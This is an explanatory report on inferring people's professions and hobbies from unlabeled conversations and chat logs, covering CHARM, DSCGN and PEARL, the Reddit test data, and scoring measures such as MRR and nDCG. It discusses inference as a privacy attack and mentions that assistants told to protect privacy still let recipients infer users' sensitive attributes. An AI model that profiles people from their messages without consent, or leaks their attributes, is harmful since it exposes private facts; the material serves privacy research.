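# Inferring Professions and Hobbies from Unlabeled Conversations, and What Chat Logs Reveal

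## How a conversation gives away a job or a hobby

Personal attribute prediction means inferring facts about people, such as their age, home town, profession or hobbies, from writing that doesn't state those facts outright. The writing may be posts on a forum such as Reddit, or a chat log, the stored record of one person's conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Computer scientists developed the methods mainly so that chatbots and recommendation services could suit their answers to the person using them, but anyone who holds a person's messages can use the same methods to build a profile of that person without asking.

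*CHARM*, a 2020 paper by Tigunova, Yates and colleagues about a prediction system of that name, gives a short, made-up message from a traveler just back from London. The traveler complains that the hotel was a headache and that half the trip was spent in bed with a fever, then ends with "So glad to be back home finishing the masts on my galleon." The message mentions the visit and the fever directly, although a program has to take account of the words "in bed with" to tell that the fever was an illness and the headache only a bad hotel. The traveler never names a hobby, but a galleon is a sixteenth-century sailing warship, and someone fitting masts to one at home is almost certainly building a model.

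Researchers call "hobby" an attribute and "model ships" an attribute value, or possible answer. "Galleon" and "masts" are cues, words that make one value more likely than another. An utterance is a single message or post.

### Disclosure, inference and memorization

Disclosure is personal information that users state in a conversation, and inference is unstated information that someone works out from cues. *Listening between the Lines* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both with the same job. "I work for Microsoft as a software engineer" is an explicit assertion, and a program can extract the job by matching a simple pattern. "I write product code in Redmond" names neither the job nor the employer. To infer them, a reader needs to know that Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and that people who write product code are usually software engineers.

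People imply personal facts roughly as often as they state them, at least in one large collection of written chats. In *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) took about 59,000 sentences, each paired with a fact about its speaker, and checked whether the sentence contained that fact word for word. Slightly more than half did not. "I work as a receptionist in my day job" contains its fact, while "I am in the 99th height percentile" implies that the speaker is tall without using the word. Their best model scored 59 out of 100 on the stated facts and 39 on the implied ones. Real conversation may well be less direct than this, since the sentences came from paid workers who were told to work a handful of given facts into a short chat.

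In the 2019 paper, Tigunova and colleagues also estimated the limit of searching for stated facts. They calculated the score of an imaginary program that catches every profession a film character mentions and guesses at random when none comes up. On a scale where 1 means the right profession always tops the list, this program would score 0.21. Their best trained model, which also used cues, scored 0.43 on the same film scripts.

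People often confuse inference with memorization. A language model learns to predict words from a very large body of text, and it can sometimes reproduce pieces of that text, including a stranger's phone number. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Beyond Memorization* that this risk is limited to the training text, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text it is given. In their example, a forum user complains about an intersection on the way to work and the wait for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, answered that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. It could infer this from what it had learned about Melbourne's traffic, without having learned anything about the writer.

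*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a memorized fact as a link between a person, a property and a value that a model has learned well enough to repeat when asked. Models tend to lump together people who seldom appear in the training text and lose the details about them. Memorization therefore mostly concerns people who have been written about a good deal, while inference is possible for anyone whose messages somebody else can read.

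Some of what looks like memorization is closer to guesswork. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given a person's name, a model produced the right email address less than once in a thousand tries. The correct answers came mainly from common patterns such as firstname.lastname, whether or not the address had been in the training text. Many of the phone numbers the models got right followed a prompt that already contained a nearly identical fax number. When the researchers kept only the prompts that shared little text with the answer, almost no correct answers remained. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the leading systems.

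Inference can also run ahead of its evidence. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve language models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies. The models then had to write something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. A further model sorted every resulting claim into one of four classes:

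- grounded, if it restated what the person had revealed;
- reasonable, if it lay one common-sense step away;
- stereotype, if it drew on what is typical of a group;
- fabricated, if it had no basis.

On a sample of 400 claims, the sorting agreed with a human annotator's nine times out of ten. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were stereotypes or fabrications. By this scheme, the step from the galleon to model ships is reasonable, but adding that the builder must be a retired man would be a stereotype. Choosing a birthday gift produced 27% unsupported claims, and describing the apartment produced 59%. A claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the person's hidden full profile, because three facts could not have justified it.

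### Why conversation is hard material

Earlier programs for extracting facts from text worked on news stories and Wikipedia articles, which state facts more explicitly than conversation usually does. Utterances in conversation are short and colloquial, they jump between topics, and most have nothing to do with the writer's work. Explicit statements such as "I am a student" are infrequent, according to the *CHARM* paper. In Tigunova and colleagues' 2019 study, a search for "I am" followed by a profession also caught misleading phrases such as "they think I am a doctor", which human annotators had to remove from the test data.

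Jobs also share vocabulary. If a user writes about research, a lab and teaching, scientist and teacher are both good guesses. *Low-resource Personal Attribute Prediction from Conversations* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names student and teacher as hard to tell apart because the same words surround them. The *CHARM* system tended to mistake dentists, nurses, pharmacists and surgeons for doctors. It also mistook salespeople and accountants for brokers, since all of them write about money. Among hobbies, it confused fishing with fish keeping, and skiing with snowboarding. Several of these errors are still informative, such as listing a surgeon as a doctor, although a test that accepts only the exact value counts them as wrong.

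A message may also be about someone other than the writer. A woman whose husband is a nurse may ask a chatbot about night shifts, dosages and hospital pay, and unless she mentions him, her questions look the same as a nurse's. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, faced this problem when they used a language model to sort messages from donated ChatGPT histories by the kind of personal information in them. They instructed the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Job and education was the largest category, with a quarter of the flagged messages, but an unknown share of those may be about spouses, children or clients. The assumption is practical and probably right more often than not, but it most affects the job and education category, which is also what people most often discuss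 on behalf of others.

Tense and intention matter too. One speaker in Wang and colleagues' collection says that an ultimate goal would be "calling a ball game". The right inference is that this person wants to be an umpire, but a program that relied only on the baseball words might record umpiring as the person's current job.

Conversations can give away a job or a hobby because weak cues add up. A tennis player might say "court", but Liu and colleagues observe that writers who repeatedly use "law", "legal", "court" and "constitution" together are probably lawyers. Even one conversation can reveal a lot. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 artificial conversations about mental health, and its first answer was correct for 76.5% of the attributes. Conversations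 about mental health are full of personal detail, so a chat log of recipe requests would yield less.

### Labels, and how to do without them

The usual way to build a predictor is to train a program on labeled data, meaning text from users whose profession is already known, so that it learns how nurses write and how plumbers write. This works well for an attribute with few possible values, such as age group, but poorly for hobbies, which have many. *CHARM* listed 149 hobbies and 71 professions and gathered about 6,000 Reddit users for each of the two attributes. Popular values had up to 500 users, but the average was 23, and the analysis of model aircraft relied on two. Labeling by hand is also slow. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labeling 520 Reddit profiles.

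Zero-shot prediction, in which a system predicts values it saw no labeled examples of, is one way around the shortage. *CHARM* learns from users with some professions or hobbies and then has to recognize others. It might train on common hobbies such as sports and reading, then have to identify a home brewer. To do this, it must learn what kind of word reveals a profession or hobby in general. If the training data contain physicians who write that they stayed late at the hospital, then "library" should stand out in a message from someone who stayed late at the library, even if the training data contain no students. Outside documents, such as Wikipedia pages, supply the connection between libraries and students.

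Two systems from 2022 went further and used no labeled users for any attribute value. *Personal Attribute Prediction from Conversations* (Liu, Chen and Shen, 2022) introduced the first, DSCGN, which still drew on Wikipedia, and described its setting as pushing zero-shot "to the extreme". Later that year, an overlapping team produced PEARL, which dropped Wikipedia and used only users' unlabeled utterances.

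Although the conversations are unlabeled, both systems rely on prior knowledge. Both start from a fixed list of values and rank them for each user, so neither could discover a hobby that is missing from the list. Both also use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned a great deal about which words belong together by filling in missing words in a large quantity of other text. Labels are still necessary for measuring accuracy, and the 2022 researchers scored their systems against the labels that the *CHARM* team had prepared. Someone who runs such a system on a new group of people gets a ranking for each person, but can't tell how often the rankings are right without knowing the true answers for at least some of them.

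Models such as BERT represent words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers (several hundred in BERT's case) arranged so that words or texts with similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean greater similarity. BERT computes a new embedding for each occurrence of a word, so "court" near "judge" gets different numbers from "court" near "racket". DSCGN uses BERT's training in filling blanks more directly, by having it list possible substitutes for each occurrence of a word. Words with largely the same substitutes as "doctor" then count as signs of that profession.

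Similarity in meaning between a person's words and a profession is not enough to identify their job. One of the simplest methods in the 2019 study averaged the embeddings of the words in an utterance and picked the profession with the nearest embedding. On Reddit users it scored 0.15, against 0.51 for the best model trained on labeled data. Averaging gives "yesterday" and "coffee" the same weight as "scalpel", and most words in a conversation reveal little about the speaker's job. Much of the ingenuity in later systems goes into finding the few words that do.

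### From personal assistants to profiling

These systems are meant to fill personal knowledge bases, which are structured records of a user's attributes that chatbots, search engines and recommendation services can consult. The 2019 paper opens with a dialogue in which someone asks an assistant for a place to have "brekky". The assistant infers from the word that the user is Australian and suggests porridge. The user then asks what to do with the kids, having already been to the zoo, and the assistant suggests an amusement ride about a city's scary history, missing the cue that the children are young. A better suggestion would have been the dolphins at the aquarium. *Personal Trait Extraction*, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' project page for this work, likewise describes its collection of Reddit users' traits as a way to improve search, recommendations and conversational agents.

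In 2019, Tigunova and colleagues argued for keeping the inferred facts in an explicit record, partly so that users could see what a system had stored about them and decide whether to consent. That safeguard depends on the operator, though, and the inference can be made from the text alone. The Reddit data behind *CHARM* and its successors consisted of public posts collected in bulk, and their writers were discussing other things at the time.

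By 2023 Staab and colleagues were describing the same ability as an attack, in which somebody gathers a person's posts and uses a language model to infer what the writer never meant to reveal. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that a Reddit user's favorite forums could always reveal hobbies, but that profiling people from messy text took expertise and seemed too laborious to do on a large scale until language models could do it. It also cautions that many demonstrations use curated texts known to contain personal information, and that ordinary posts are noisier. Zaman and Garimella warn that as chatbots begin to carry advertising, the companies that run them could act on inferred profiles without users' awareness or consent.

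Users can choose not to mention their job, but avoiding every word associated with it is much harder. The same problem arises with software that is told to be discreet. *InferPriv* (2026) examined assistants that write replies on a user's behalf using stored information about that user. In one of its tests, the assistants were told to protect privacy, and their replies never stated a sensitive attribute directly. Recipients could still infer one at rates between 21% and 25%, and giving the assistants more time to reason barely lowered those rates.

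## The Reddit test data and how guesses are scored

Tigunova and colleagues prepared two sets of Reddit users for CHARM, one with a known profession for each user and one with a known hobby. Liu and colleagues reused them for DSCGN and PEARL. The meaning of the three systems' scores depends on how the researchers determined each user's profession or hobby, and on how the scoring formulas treat near misses.

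### From Reddit posts to labeled users

The data came from a public archive of Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. To make the text resemble conversation, the researchers kept only posts of 10 to 40 words that contained a pronoun such as "I" or "you", from users with 10 to 50 posts. They left out dating forums, which hold plenty of personal detail but little conversation. For professions they also left out forums about fantasy and video games, where someone who writes "I am a priest" may be describing a character. They then kept only users who mentioned at least one entry from lists of professions and hobbies taken from Wikipedia, which left roughly 250,000 candidates for profession and 500,000 for hobby.

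Many people mention a job without having it, and there were far too many candidates to check by hand. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a few hand-written rules of thumb, called labeling functions. Each rule looks at an example and either votes for a label or abstains. The Snorkel software compares the votes over the whole collection, giving more weight to rules that tend to agree with the others and less to rules that tend to conflict with them. This lets it estimate how reliable each rule is without any correct answers to check against. It then outputs a probability for each label.

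Tigunova and colleagues wrote two rules for each attribute. The pattern rule looked for explicit assertions such as "I work as", "my job is" or "I'm a", followed within two words by a profession from the list. For hobbies, it used looser phrases, including "I like", "I love" and "I play". It voted against a value when it found "I hate", "I can't stand" or a negated phrase. The vocabulary rule counted words typical of each value, such as "cider" and "yeast" for home brewing, and voted for the value when the count was high enough. Two rules are few for a method that learns from agreement, because a conflict between them doesn't by itself show which one was wrong.

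For a hand-checked sample of about 100 users per attribute, three judges decided which of the values mentioned in a post really applied to the writer. A value counted if at least two of them agreed. In the post "My dad bought me a chess board even though I enjoy video games more", for example, the writer's hobby is video games, not chess. The researchers then set Snorkel's confidence threshold at the level where 90% of its labels matched the judges' (a precision of 0.9).

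They compared this with how often individual judges matched the majority verdict, which was 91% of the time for professions and 88% for hobbies, so Snorkel looked about as good as a person. The comparison slightly favors the judges, since each judge's own vote counted toward the majority. The sample also had only 100 users, so a measured 90% could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 84% to 96%, and they used the same users to choose the threshold and to report the result.

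About 13,500 users passed the threshold for profession and 11,700 for hobby. The researchers kept only the most confident cases, leaving about 6,000 users in each set and shortening the Wikipedia lists to 71 professions and 149 hobbies. *Extracting Personal Information from Conversations* (Tigunova, 2021), the doctoral dissertation that grew out of this work, gives counts that add up to 5,812 users for profession and 5,828 for hobby. Those totals average about 82 users per profession and 39 per hobby, so the average of 23 given in the CHARM paper and repeated in the DSCGN and PEARL papers can't be right for the final sets. The number of users per profession also varied widely, and CHARM's error analysis drew on 73 baristas, 52 screenwriters and 14 airplane pilots.

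Finally, the researchers deleted every post with an explicit assertion they had used to label a user. A user who wrote "I work as a barista" keeps the label, but the system under test has to infer it from the user's other posts.

### Scoring a ranked list

For each user, a system ranks all 71 professions from most to least likely. Both measures that these studies report give partial credit, so for a nurse, a system that ranks "doctor" first and "nurse" second scores higher than one that ranks "nurse" last. Marking only the top answer as right or wrong would score the two systems the same.

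Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over N cases is

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

The other measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each correct answer in the list earns 1 divided by log₂(position + 1), and nDCG divides the total by the highest total that any ordering could have earned. With a single correct answer the highest total is 1/log₂(2), which is 1, so the formula shrinks to

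nDCG = 1/log₂(rank + 1)

For a user who is in fact a nurse, the scores depend on where "nurse" appears in the list:

| Position of the true job | Reciprocal rank | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 71st (last) | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Reciprocal rank falls steeply as the correct answer moves down the list, while nDCG falls slowly and never gets near zero on a list of this length. An nDCG of 0.5 is therefore a weaker result than it sounds. In their DSCGN paper, Liu and colleagues list values between 0.02 and 0.07 for several older models that they retrained. These can't be ordinary nDCG scores, because a complete ranking can't score below 0.16 for professions or 0.14 for hobbies. Liu and colleagues may have counted only the top few places for those models.

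### Averaging over jobs or over people

Tigunova and colleagues averaged nDCG over users, so each user counts equally. For MRR, they first averaged within each profession and then took the mean of the 71 results, so every profession counts equally however many people have it. The later papers averaged both measures the same way.

Suppose a test contained 500 students, all with their true job ranked first, and 20 plumbers, all with theirs ranked tenth. The MRR would be 0.97 if averaged over users, because the plumbers would barely lower it, but 0.55 if averaged over the two jobs. In the real data, a profession with the maximum of 500 users accounts for nearly 9% of the nDCG score but only 1/71 (1.4%) of the MRR. CHARM's analysis of model aircraft rests on two users, who together count as much toward the hobby MRR as 500 fans of a popular hobby.

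The choice of average can change which system looks best. Tigunova's dissertation reports both versions of MRR for the 2019 study's film characters. They had 43 professions, with 194 criminals and only 8 engineers. When scores were averaged over characters, a simple statistical classifier got 0.46, slightly ahead of a neural network at 0.43. When they were averaged over professions, the classifier got 0.20 and the network 0.50. The classifier evidently did much better on common professions than on rare ones.

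The average over users is more useful to a company that wants to suit its answers to most of its customers. The average over jobs gives a better idea of how exposed people in unusual lines of work are. Neither average gives the chance that a particular person's top-ranked job is the right one.

### Chance level

A score means little without the score of a system that never reads the text. Imagine a program that gives every user the same list of 71 professions in some fixed order. Each profession has exactly one position on it, so the reciprocal ranks for the 71 professions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/71. Averaged over professions, the MRR is

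(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/71) / 71 = 4.85 / 71 = 0.068

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H₇₁, so the chance level for n values is Hₙ/n. For 149 hobbies it is 5.58/149, or 0.037. The order of the list doesn't affect the score, because moving one job up moves others down. Putting students at the top because Reddit has many of them therefore doesn't raise the score. A program that reshuffles the list for every user gets the same score on average.

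A randomly shuffled list has an expected nDCG equal to the average of 1/log₂(rank + 1) over all positions, or 0.23 for professions and 0.19 for hobbies. Because nDCG counts every user equally, a program that gives everyone the same list, with the most common professions first, will beat 0.23 without reading anything the users wrote.

Several published results are close to these levels. When Liu and colleagues introduced PEARL, they also ran five general-purpose text classifiers on the Reddit data. Three of them scored an MRR of 0.07 and an nDCG of 0.24 to 0.26 on professions, and an MRR of 0.04 and an nDCG of 0.19 to 0.21 on hobbies. Those three had learned almost nothing about the users, although a reader who saw only the nDCG scores might think they were a quarter of the way to a perfect score.

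### What an MRR can hide

PEARL's MRR on professions was 0.49. It is tempting to read that as "right about half the time", but the figure fixes only an upper limit. Suppose a system puts the true profession first in a share p of cases, with every profession counting equally, and in the remaining cases puts it as low as possible, in 71st place. Its MRR is then

p + (1 − p)/71

Setting this equal to 0.49 gives p = 0.48. If the correct answer ranked above last place in any of the misses, those misses would add more to the score, and p would have to be lower. So the system's first guess was right in at most about 48% of cases. By the same reasoning, PEARL's score of 0.31 on hobbies means its first guess was right in at most 30.5% of cases.

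An MRR of 0.49 is compatible with a correct first guess anywhere from 0% to 48% of the time, because a system that always ranked the true profession second would score 0.5 without ever ranking it first. The 48% limit applies to the average over professions, so the share of users with a correct first guess could be higher if the system did best on the common jobs.

Two systems can behave very differently and still have nearly the same MRR. A system that ranks the true job first for half of the professions and last for the other half has an MRR of 0.507, while one that always ranks it second has an MRR of 0.5. With equal numbers of users in each profession, their nDCG scores are 0.58 and 0.63, so nDCG puts them in the opposite order. The first system is better for sending each user one advertisement because it is exactly right half the time, and the second is better for checking a shortlist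 by hand because the true job is always near the top.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Top-k accuracy directly measures how often a user's true value is among the first k guesses. If "nurse" is the third guess for a nurse, it counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3. Ranking 71 professions at random gives a top-1 accuracy of 1.4% and a top-3 accuracy of 4.2%. The CHARM, DSCGN and PEARL papers report only MRR and nDCG, so this report uses the 48% limit instead of a measured top-k accuracy.

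Other studies have a system commit to one answer per person, and then two kinds of error matter. Take 100 users, 20 of them nurses, and a program that names 25 people as nurses and is right about 15. Its precision, the share of its "nurse" answers that are correct, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of actual nurses it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

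which here gives 0.67. It lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't earn a high F1 by calling everyone a nurse. Weighted F1 computes this score for every class and averages the results in proportion to each class's true size. Common classes dominate it, as they do an average over users.

Weighted F1 also has a chance level. Zaman and Garimella scored a model's guesses about the home countries of 1,057 ChatGPT users, 456 of whom lived in India and the rest in Brazil, Nigeria or Pakistan. A program that answered "India" every time would have a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 1 for India, for an F1 of 0.60. It would score 0 for the other three countries, so its weighted F1 would be 0.26, compared with the model's 0.86.

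### Comparing scores from different tests

That 0.86 and PEARL's 0.49 come from different measures, different people and different numbers of possible answers, so they still don't show that countries are nearly twice as easy to infer as jobs. The number of answers alone can change what a score means. In Tigunova's dissertation, a method that compares averaged word embeddings scored an MRR of 0.45 when it guessed which of five age brackets a film character belonged to. The chance level with five options is 0.457, so the method did no better than random guessing. With 71 professions, 0.45 would be more than six times the chance level.

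Scores also depend on the kind of text. The neural network that scored 0.43 on film scripts and 0.51 on Reddit users in 2019 reached 0.90 on chats by paid workers, with all scores averaged over speakers. Tigunova attributes the high score partly to the workers' tendency to state their assigned facts outright. Staab and colleagues also used Reddit profiles, but they collected and labeled their own, so the two Reddit studies aren't directly comparable either.

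CHARM, DSCGN and PEARL can be compared more fairly, since their developers used the same users, lists of values and formulas. Small gaps between their scores still deserve caution, because one label in ten may be wrong, and wrong labels would lower the score of even a perfect system.

### Who is missing from the test

Everyone in the two data sets had publicly stated a job or hobby, because the researchers needed an explicit statement to know the right answer. They deleted those statements afterward, but the data still include only people who had made them. The privacy question is most pressing for people who never mention their work. These people may also be careful about the other cues they leave, so the Reddit scores don't show how well the systems would do on them.

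Choosing users by confidence probably made the test easier too. The vocabulary rule favored people who often used words typical of their job or hobby, and the researchers deleted only the posts that explicitly stated that job or hobby. A home brewer who often wrote about cider and yeast was therefore more likely to enter the data set than one who seldom did, and words like "cider" and "yeast" stayed in the text as cues.

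Some near-statements of a profession or hobby also seem to have survived the deletions. The patterns cover "I work as a nurse" but not "as a nurse, I", so a post with the second phrase would remain unless it matched another pattern. Tigunova and colleagues list the ten words most useful to CHARM for various values, and these include "pilot" and "pilots" for airplane pilots, "quilting" for quilters and "baking" for bakers. Many of those mentions may not be about the poster's own job or hobby, such as a comment about somebody else's quilting. Still, the data only loosely fit Liu and colleagues' description of the task, in which users don't explicitly mention the value.

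The test data are also limited because they come from Reddit. Tigunova notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately young and that several professions are underrepresented. Reddit also sorts discussion into forums by topic, and the researchers kept all the forums outside the excluded categories, so a quilter's posts may come straight from a quilting forum. People write to a chatbot for other reasons, often to get a task done, and they may write much more. The filters on post length and number allow at most 2,000 words per Reddit user, whereas the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected average roughly a thousand messages each. Longer histories offer more cues, but also more text unrelated to the person's job.

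The scoring also assumes that each user has one correct value and that it is on the list, but 605 users in the profession set and 245 in the hobby set had more than one label. If someone both brews and swims, even a perfect ranking puts one hobby second, so it gets a reciprocal rank of 1 for one and 0.5 for the other. The labels are surely incomplete, because only about 4% of the hobby users have a second hobby on record, though most people with one hobby have others. If a system correctly guesses that a brewer also cooks, but the brewer never wrote "I love cooking", the guess counts as an error.

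Every test user has a profession from the list of 71, which has no "none of these" option. Outside the test, a retired person, or someone whose trade the researchers cut from the list, would still get a complete ranking with some job at the top. Tigunova acknowledges that in real use it may be impossible to infer any value for some users. The Reddit scores can't measure how often a system would name a job that such a person doesn't have.

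## CHARM and DSCGN: learning about professions from Wikipedia

The Hidden Attribute Models (HAMs), which Tigunova and colleagues published in 2019, are a family of neural networks that need labeled speakers for every profession they predict. A HAM turns each word into an embedding, combines the words into one embedding per utterance, and combines the utterances into one embedding for the speaker. A final layer converts that into a probability for each profession. The simplest version gives every word and utterance equal weight. The better versions use attention, which means that the network learns how much each word or utterance should count. Each word gets a raw score w, and its weight among the words of the utterance is

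αⱼ = exp(wⱼ) / (exp(w₁) + … + exp(w_M))

so the weights add up to 1 and a few telling words can dominate. In a test on film scripts, the version with attention over both words and utterances scored an MRR of 0.42. Without the attention over utterances, it scored 0.34.

The words this version linked to each profession are a good way to check what it learned. It linked "theory", "mathematical" and "species" to scientists, and "governors" and "senate" to politicians. Its top words for waiters included "stalkers" and "murdered", which evidently came from the plot of one film.

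A HAM can learn such links only from labeled people who have the profession. When the researchers trained the same version on Reddit users and tested it on film characters, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.34 when they trained it on other film characters. One reason was that the Reddit training data had no astronauts or monarchs, so the network tended to label astronauts as scientists. Adding a profession to a HAM requires finding and labeling more people. CHARM (Conversational Hidden Attribute Retrieval Model) instead retrieves information about professions from web documents.

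### From posts to a search query

CHARM predicts a user's profession by picking the most informative words from their posts, running them as a search query, and checking which profession's documents match best. Tigunova and colleagues give the example of a user who "stayed late at the library yesterday" and studied for an exam to get better grades than the other students in the class.

BERT produces an embedding for each word in the posts, based on its context. Another layer turns each embedding into a score that estimates how much the word helps to identify a profession. CHARM keeps the highest-scoring words, usually 10 or 15, as the query. In the example, the query is "library studied exam grades classmates", which leaves out words such as "yesterday" and "could".

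A ranking program then scores every document in a collection against the query. The researchers had already attached one or more professions to each document. They tried two ranking programs:

- BM25 is a standard search formula. It rewards documents that contain the query words, and rare words count for more than common ones.
- KNRM is a small neural network that also compares embeddings, so "exam" can match a page that mentions only tests.

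For the example query, the Wikipedia page on the dean's list, an honor roll for college students with high grades, scores higher than the page on junior doctors.

Finally, CHARM combines the document scores into one score per profession, using the average or the highest score among that profession's documents. "Student" ranks first because its documents match the query. CHARM can rank it first even if the training data contained no students.

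Tigunova and colleagues built three document collections for each attribute. The smallest held the Wikipedia pages for the professions or hobbies themselves, such as the page on baristas, averaging about two pages per profession and one per hobby. A larger one added pages from related Wikipedia categories, which cover topics such as a job's tools and specialties. For the third, they searched the web for phrases such as "my favorite hobby is" followed by each hobby, and kept up to 100 results per profession or hobby.

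### Training by reward

The Reddit posts weren't labeled with the right words to pick, only with the user's profession, which the model predicts several steps later. Ordinary neural network training also fails here. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the final error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. But the query consists of the 10 top-scoring words, and a tiny change in a word's score usually doesn't change which words those are. The error then stays the same, so the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the parameters.

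CHARM gets around this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. During training, CHARM converts the word scores into probabilities and draws the query words at random, one at a time, without drawing the same one twice. A word with a low score therefore still has some chance of selection, which lets the system discover useful words that it had underrated. After each draw, CHARM runs the search with the words it has so far. The reward is the nDCG of the resulting ranking, so it is 1 if the user's true profession comes first and 0.5 if it comes third. Training then adjusts BERT to increase

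J = r₁ log p₁ + r₂ log p₂ + … + r_K log p_K

where pᵢ is the probability that CHARM had given to the i-th word it drew, rᵢ is the reward after that draw, and K is the length of the query.

Suppose CHARM draws "library" and "student" ranks third, for a reward of 0.5. It then draws "exam" and "student" moves up to first, for a reward of 1. Both words become more likely in similar contexts, but the push for "exam" is twice as strong. If CHARM drew an uninformative word such as "yesterday" next and "student" stayed first, that word would also earn a reward of 1, because the reward depends on the rank reached, not the improvement. Over thousands of users this should mostly even out, since "yesterday" also appears in queries that produce poor rankings, and a word can become more likely only if others become less likely.

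To save computing time, each training search ranked the true profession against only a few wrong ones (five, according to the paper's main text). At prediction time, CHARM always picks the highest-scoring words and ranks the full list of professions. The exact form of the reward seems to matter little, since neither using reciprocal rank as the reward nor discounting the rewards of later words made a significant difference.

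### Professions with and without training examples

To test CHARM on professions it had not seen in training, the researchers split the users into ten groups so that each profession appeared in only one group. They trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. CHARM had to rank all the professions on the list, including those it had trained on. The table gives its MRR with KNRM as the ranking program. Chance levels are 0.068 for professions and 0.037 for hobbies.

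| Document collection | Documents (professions / hobbies) | MRR, professions | MRR, hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page for each value | 156 / 149 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia pages from related categories | 4,156 / 10,782 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Web search results | 6,688 / 12,312 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

CHARM's best scores, 0.41 for professions and 0.27 for hobbies, are several times the chance level. They imply that its first guess was right at most 40% of the time for professions and 27% for hobbies, with each profession or hobby weighted equally.

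Web search gave the best result for professions and the worst for hobbies. Tigunova and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly on hobbies because it returned many irrelevant pages. Anyone applying CHARM to another attribute, such as favorite food, would need labeled users to find out which collection works best. When the researchers attached random values to 20% of the documents, the MRR fell by only about 15%, which would lower a score of 0.41 to roughly 0.35.

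Learning which words to pick clearly helped. When the researchers used all of a user's words as the BM25 query, the MRR for professions was at most 0.17. With TextRank, a general method for extracting keywords, it was at most 0.26. The closest competitor used BERT to score how well a user's posts matched a document, processing the two together. It reached 0.30 with the small Wikipedia collection, slightly more than CHARM, but did worse than CHARM with the larger collections. It was also about 60 times slower because BERT had to process every pair of user and document. It took 73 minutes for 100 test cases, while CHARM took just over one minute. For the larger collections, the researchers therefore gave it only three documents per profession, which may partly explain its lower scores there.

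The test was easier than the situation the paper uses to motivate CHARM, in which a system has labeled examples for only a handful of popular hobbies and has to recognize hundreds of others. In the experiment, CHARM trained on about nine tenths of the labeled users each time, and only a small share of the values it was tested on were new. Its scores therefore don't show how well it would choose words after training on examples of only five hobbies.

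In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned nine tenths of the users to training and the rest to testing, so CHARM could train on examples of every profession. Its MRR for professions rose to 0.49. A BERT model trained directly on the labeled users scored 0.50, and a HAM scored 0.32. For hobbies, BERT scored 0.35 and CHARM at most 0.32. The gap between BERT and CHARM's best setups wasn't statistically significant.

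Having no training examples of a profession thus reduced performance by about 0.08. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of test users, but it suggests that leaving people with unusual jobs out of the training data does little to protect them, as long as the web has pages about what they do.

### Cues and confusions

Tigunova and colleagues also listed the words that CHARM scored highest for the users it assigned to each profession. For baristas these included "coffee", "starbucks", "customer" and "manager", but not "barista". For screenwriters they included "script", "screenplay" and "film". TextRank's words for baristas included "people", "first", "today" and "thanks" alongside "coffee".

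Some of CHARM's other words for baristas were "guitar", "student" and "college". These words have less to do with making coffee than with the sort of person who works in a coffee shop, or at least the sort who writes about it on Reddit. CHARM learns any word that leads to the right documents, and it can't separate evidence about someone's work from a stereotype about the people who do it. It might therefore guess that a guitar-playing student who has never worked in a café is a barista.

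The Wikipedia pages that CHARM retrieves can be only indirectly related to a profession or hobby. For ice hockey players, the top pages included "Neutral zone trap", a defensive tactic, and "Playoff beard", the custom of not shaving during the playoffs. For investors, they included pages on index funds and venture capital. CHARM's MRR was 0.68 for ice hockey and 0.52 for investors. The result for investors, who were on the profession list, was more surprising because their pages stayed distinct from those for brokers and salespeople, who also write about money.

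Most of CHARM's mistakes were between similar professions or hobbies. It took nurses and dentists for doctors and skiing for snowboarding, and it mixed up academics, teachers and students, and musicians and poets. It took chess and baseball for board games, apparently because people often use the word "game" when writing about any of them. It also confused dancing, singing and music with one another, as well as painting, photography and graphic design.

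These errors follow from the design. A nurse's posts yield a query full of hospital words, which also appear on the pages about doctors. If CHARM was never trained on an example of a nurse, it hasn't learned what nurses write that doctors don't. It can then tell them apart only if some of the query words are more common on Wikipedia's nursing pages. How much these errors matter depends on how the guess is used. A recommendation service may lose little by treating a nurse as a doctor, but an employer searching for one person's posts would be looking in the wrong place.

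### A public guessing game

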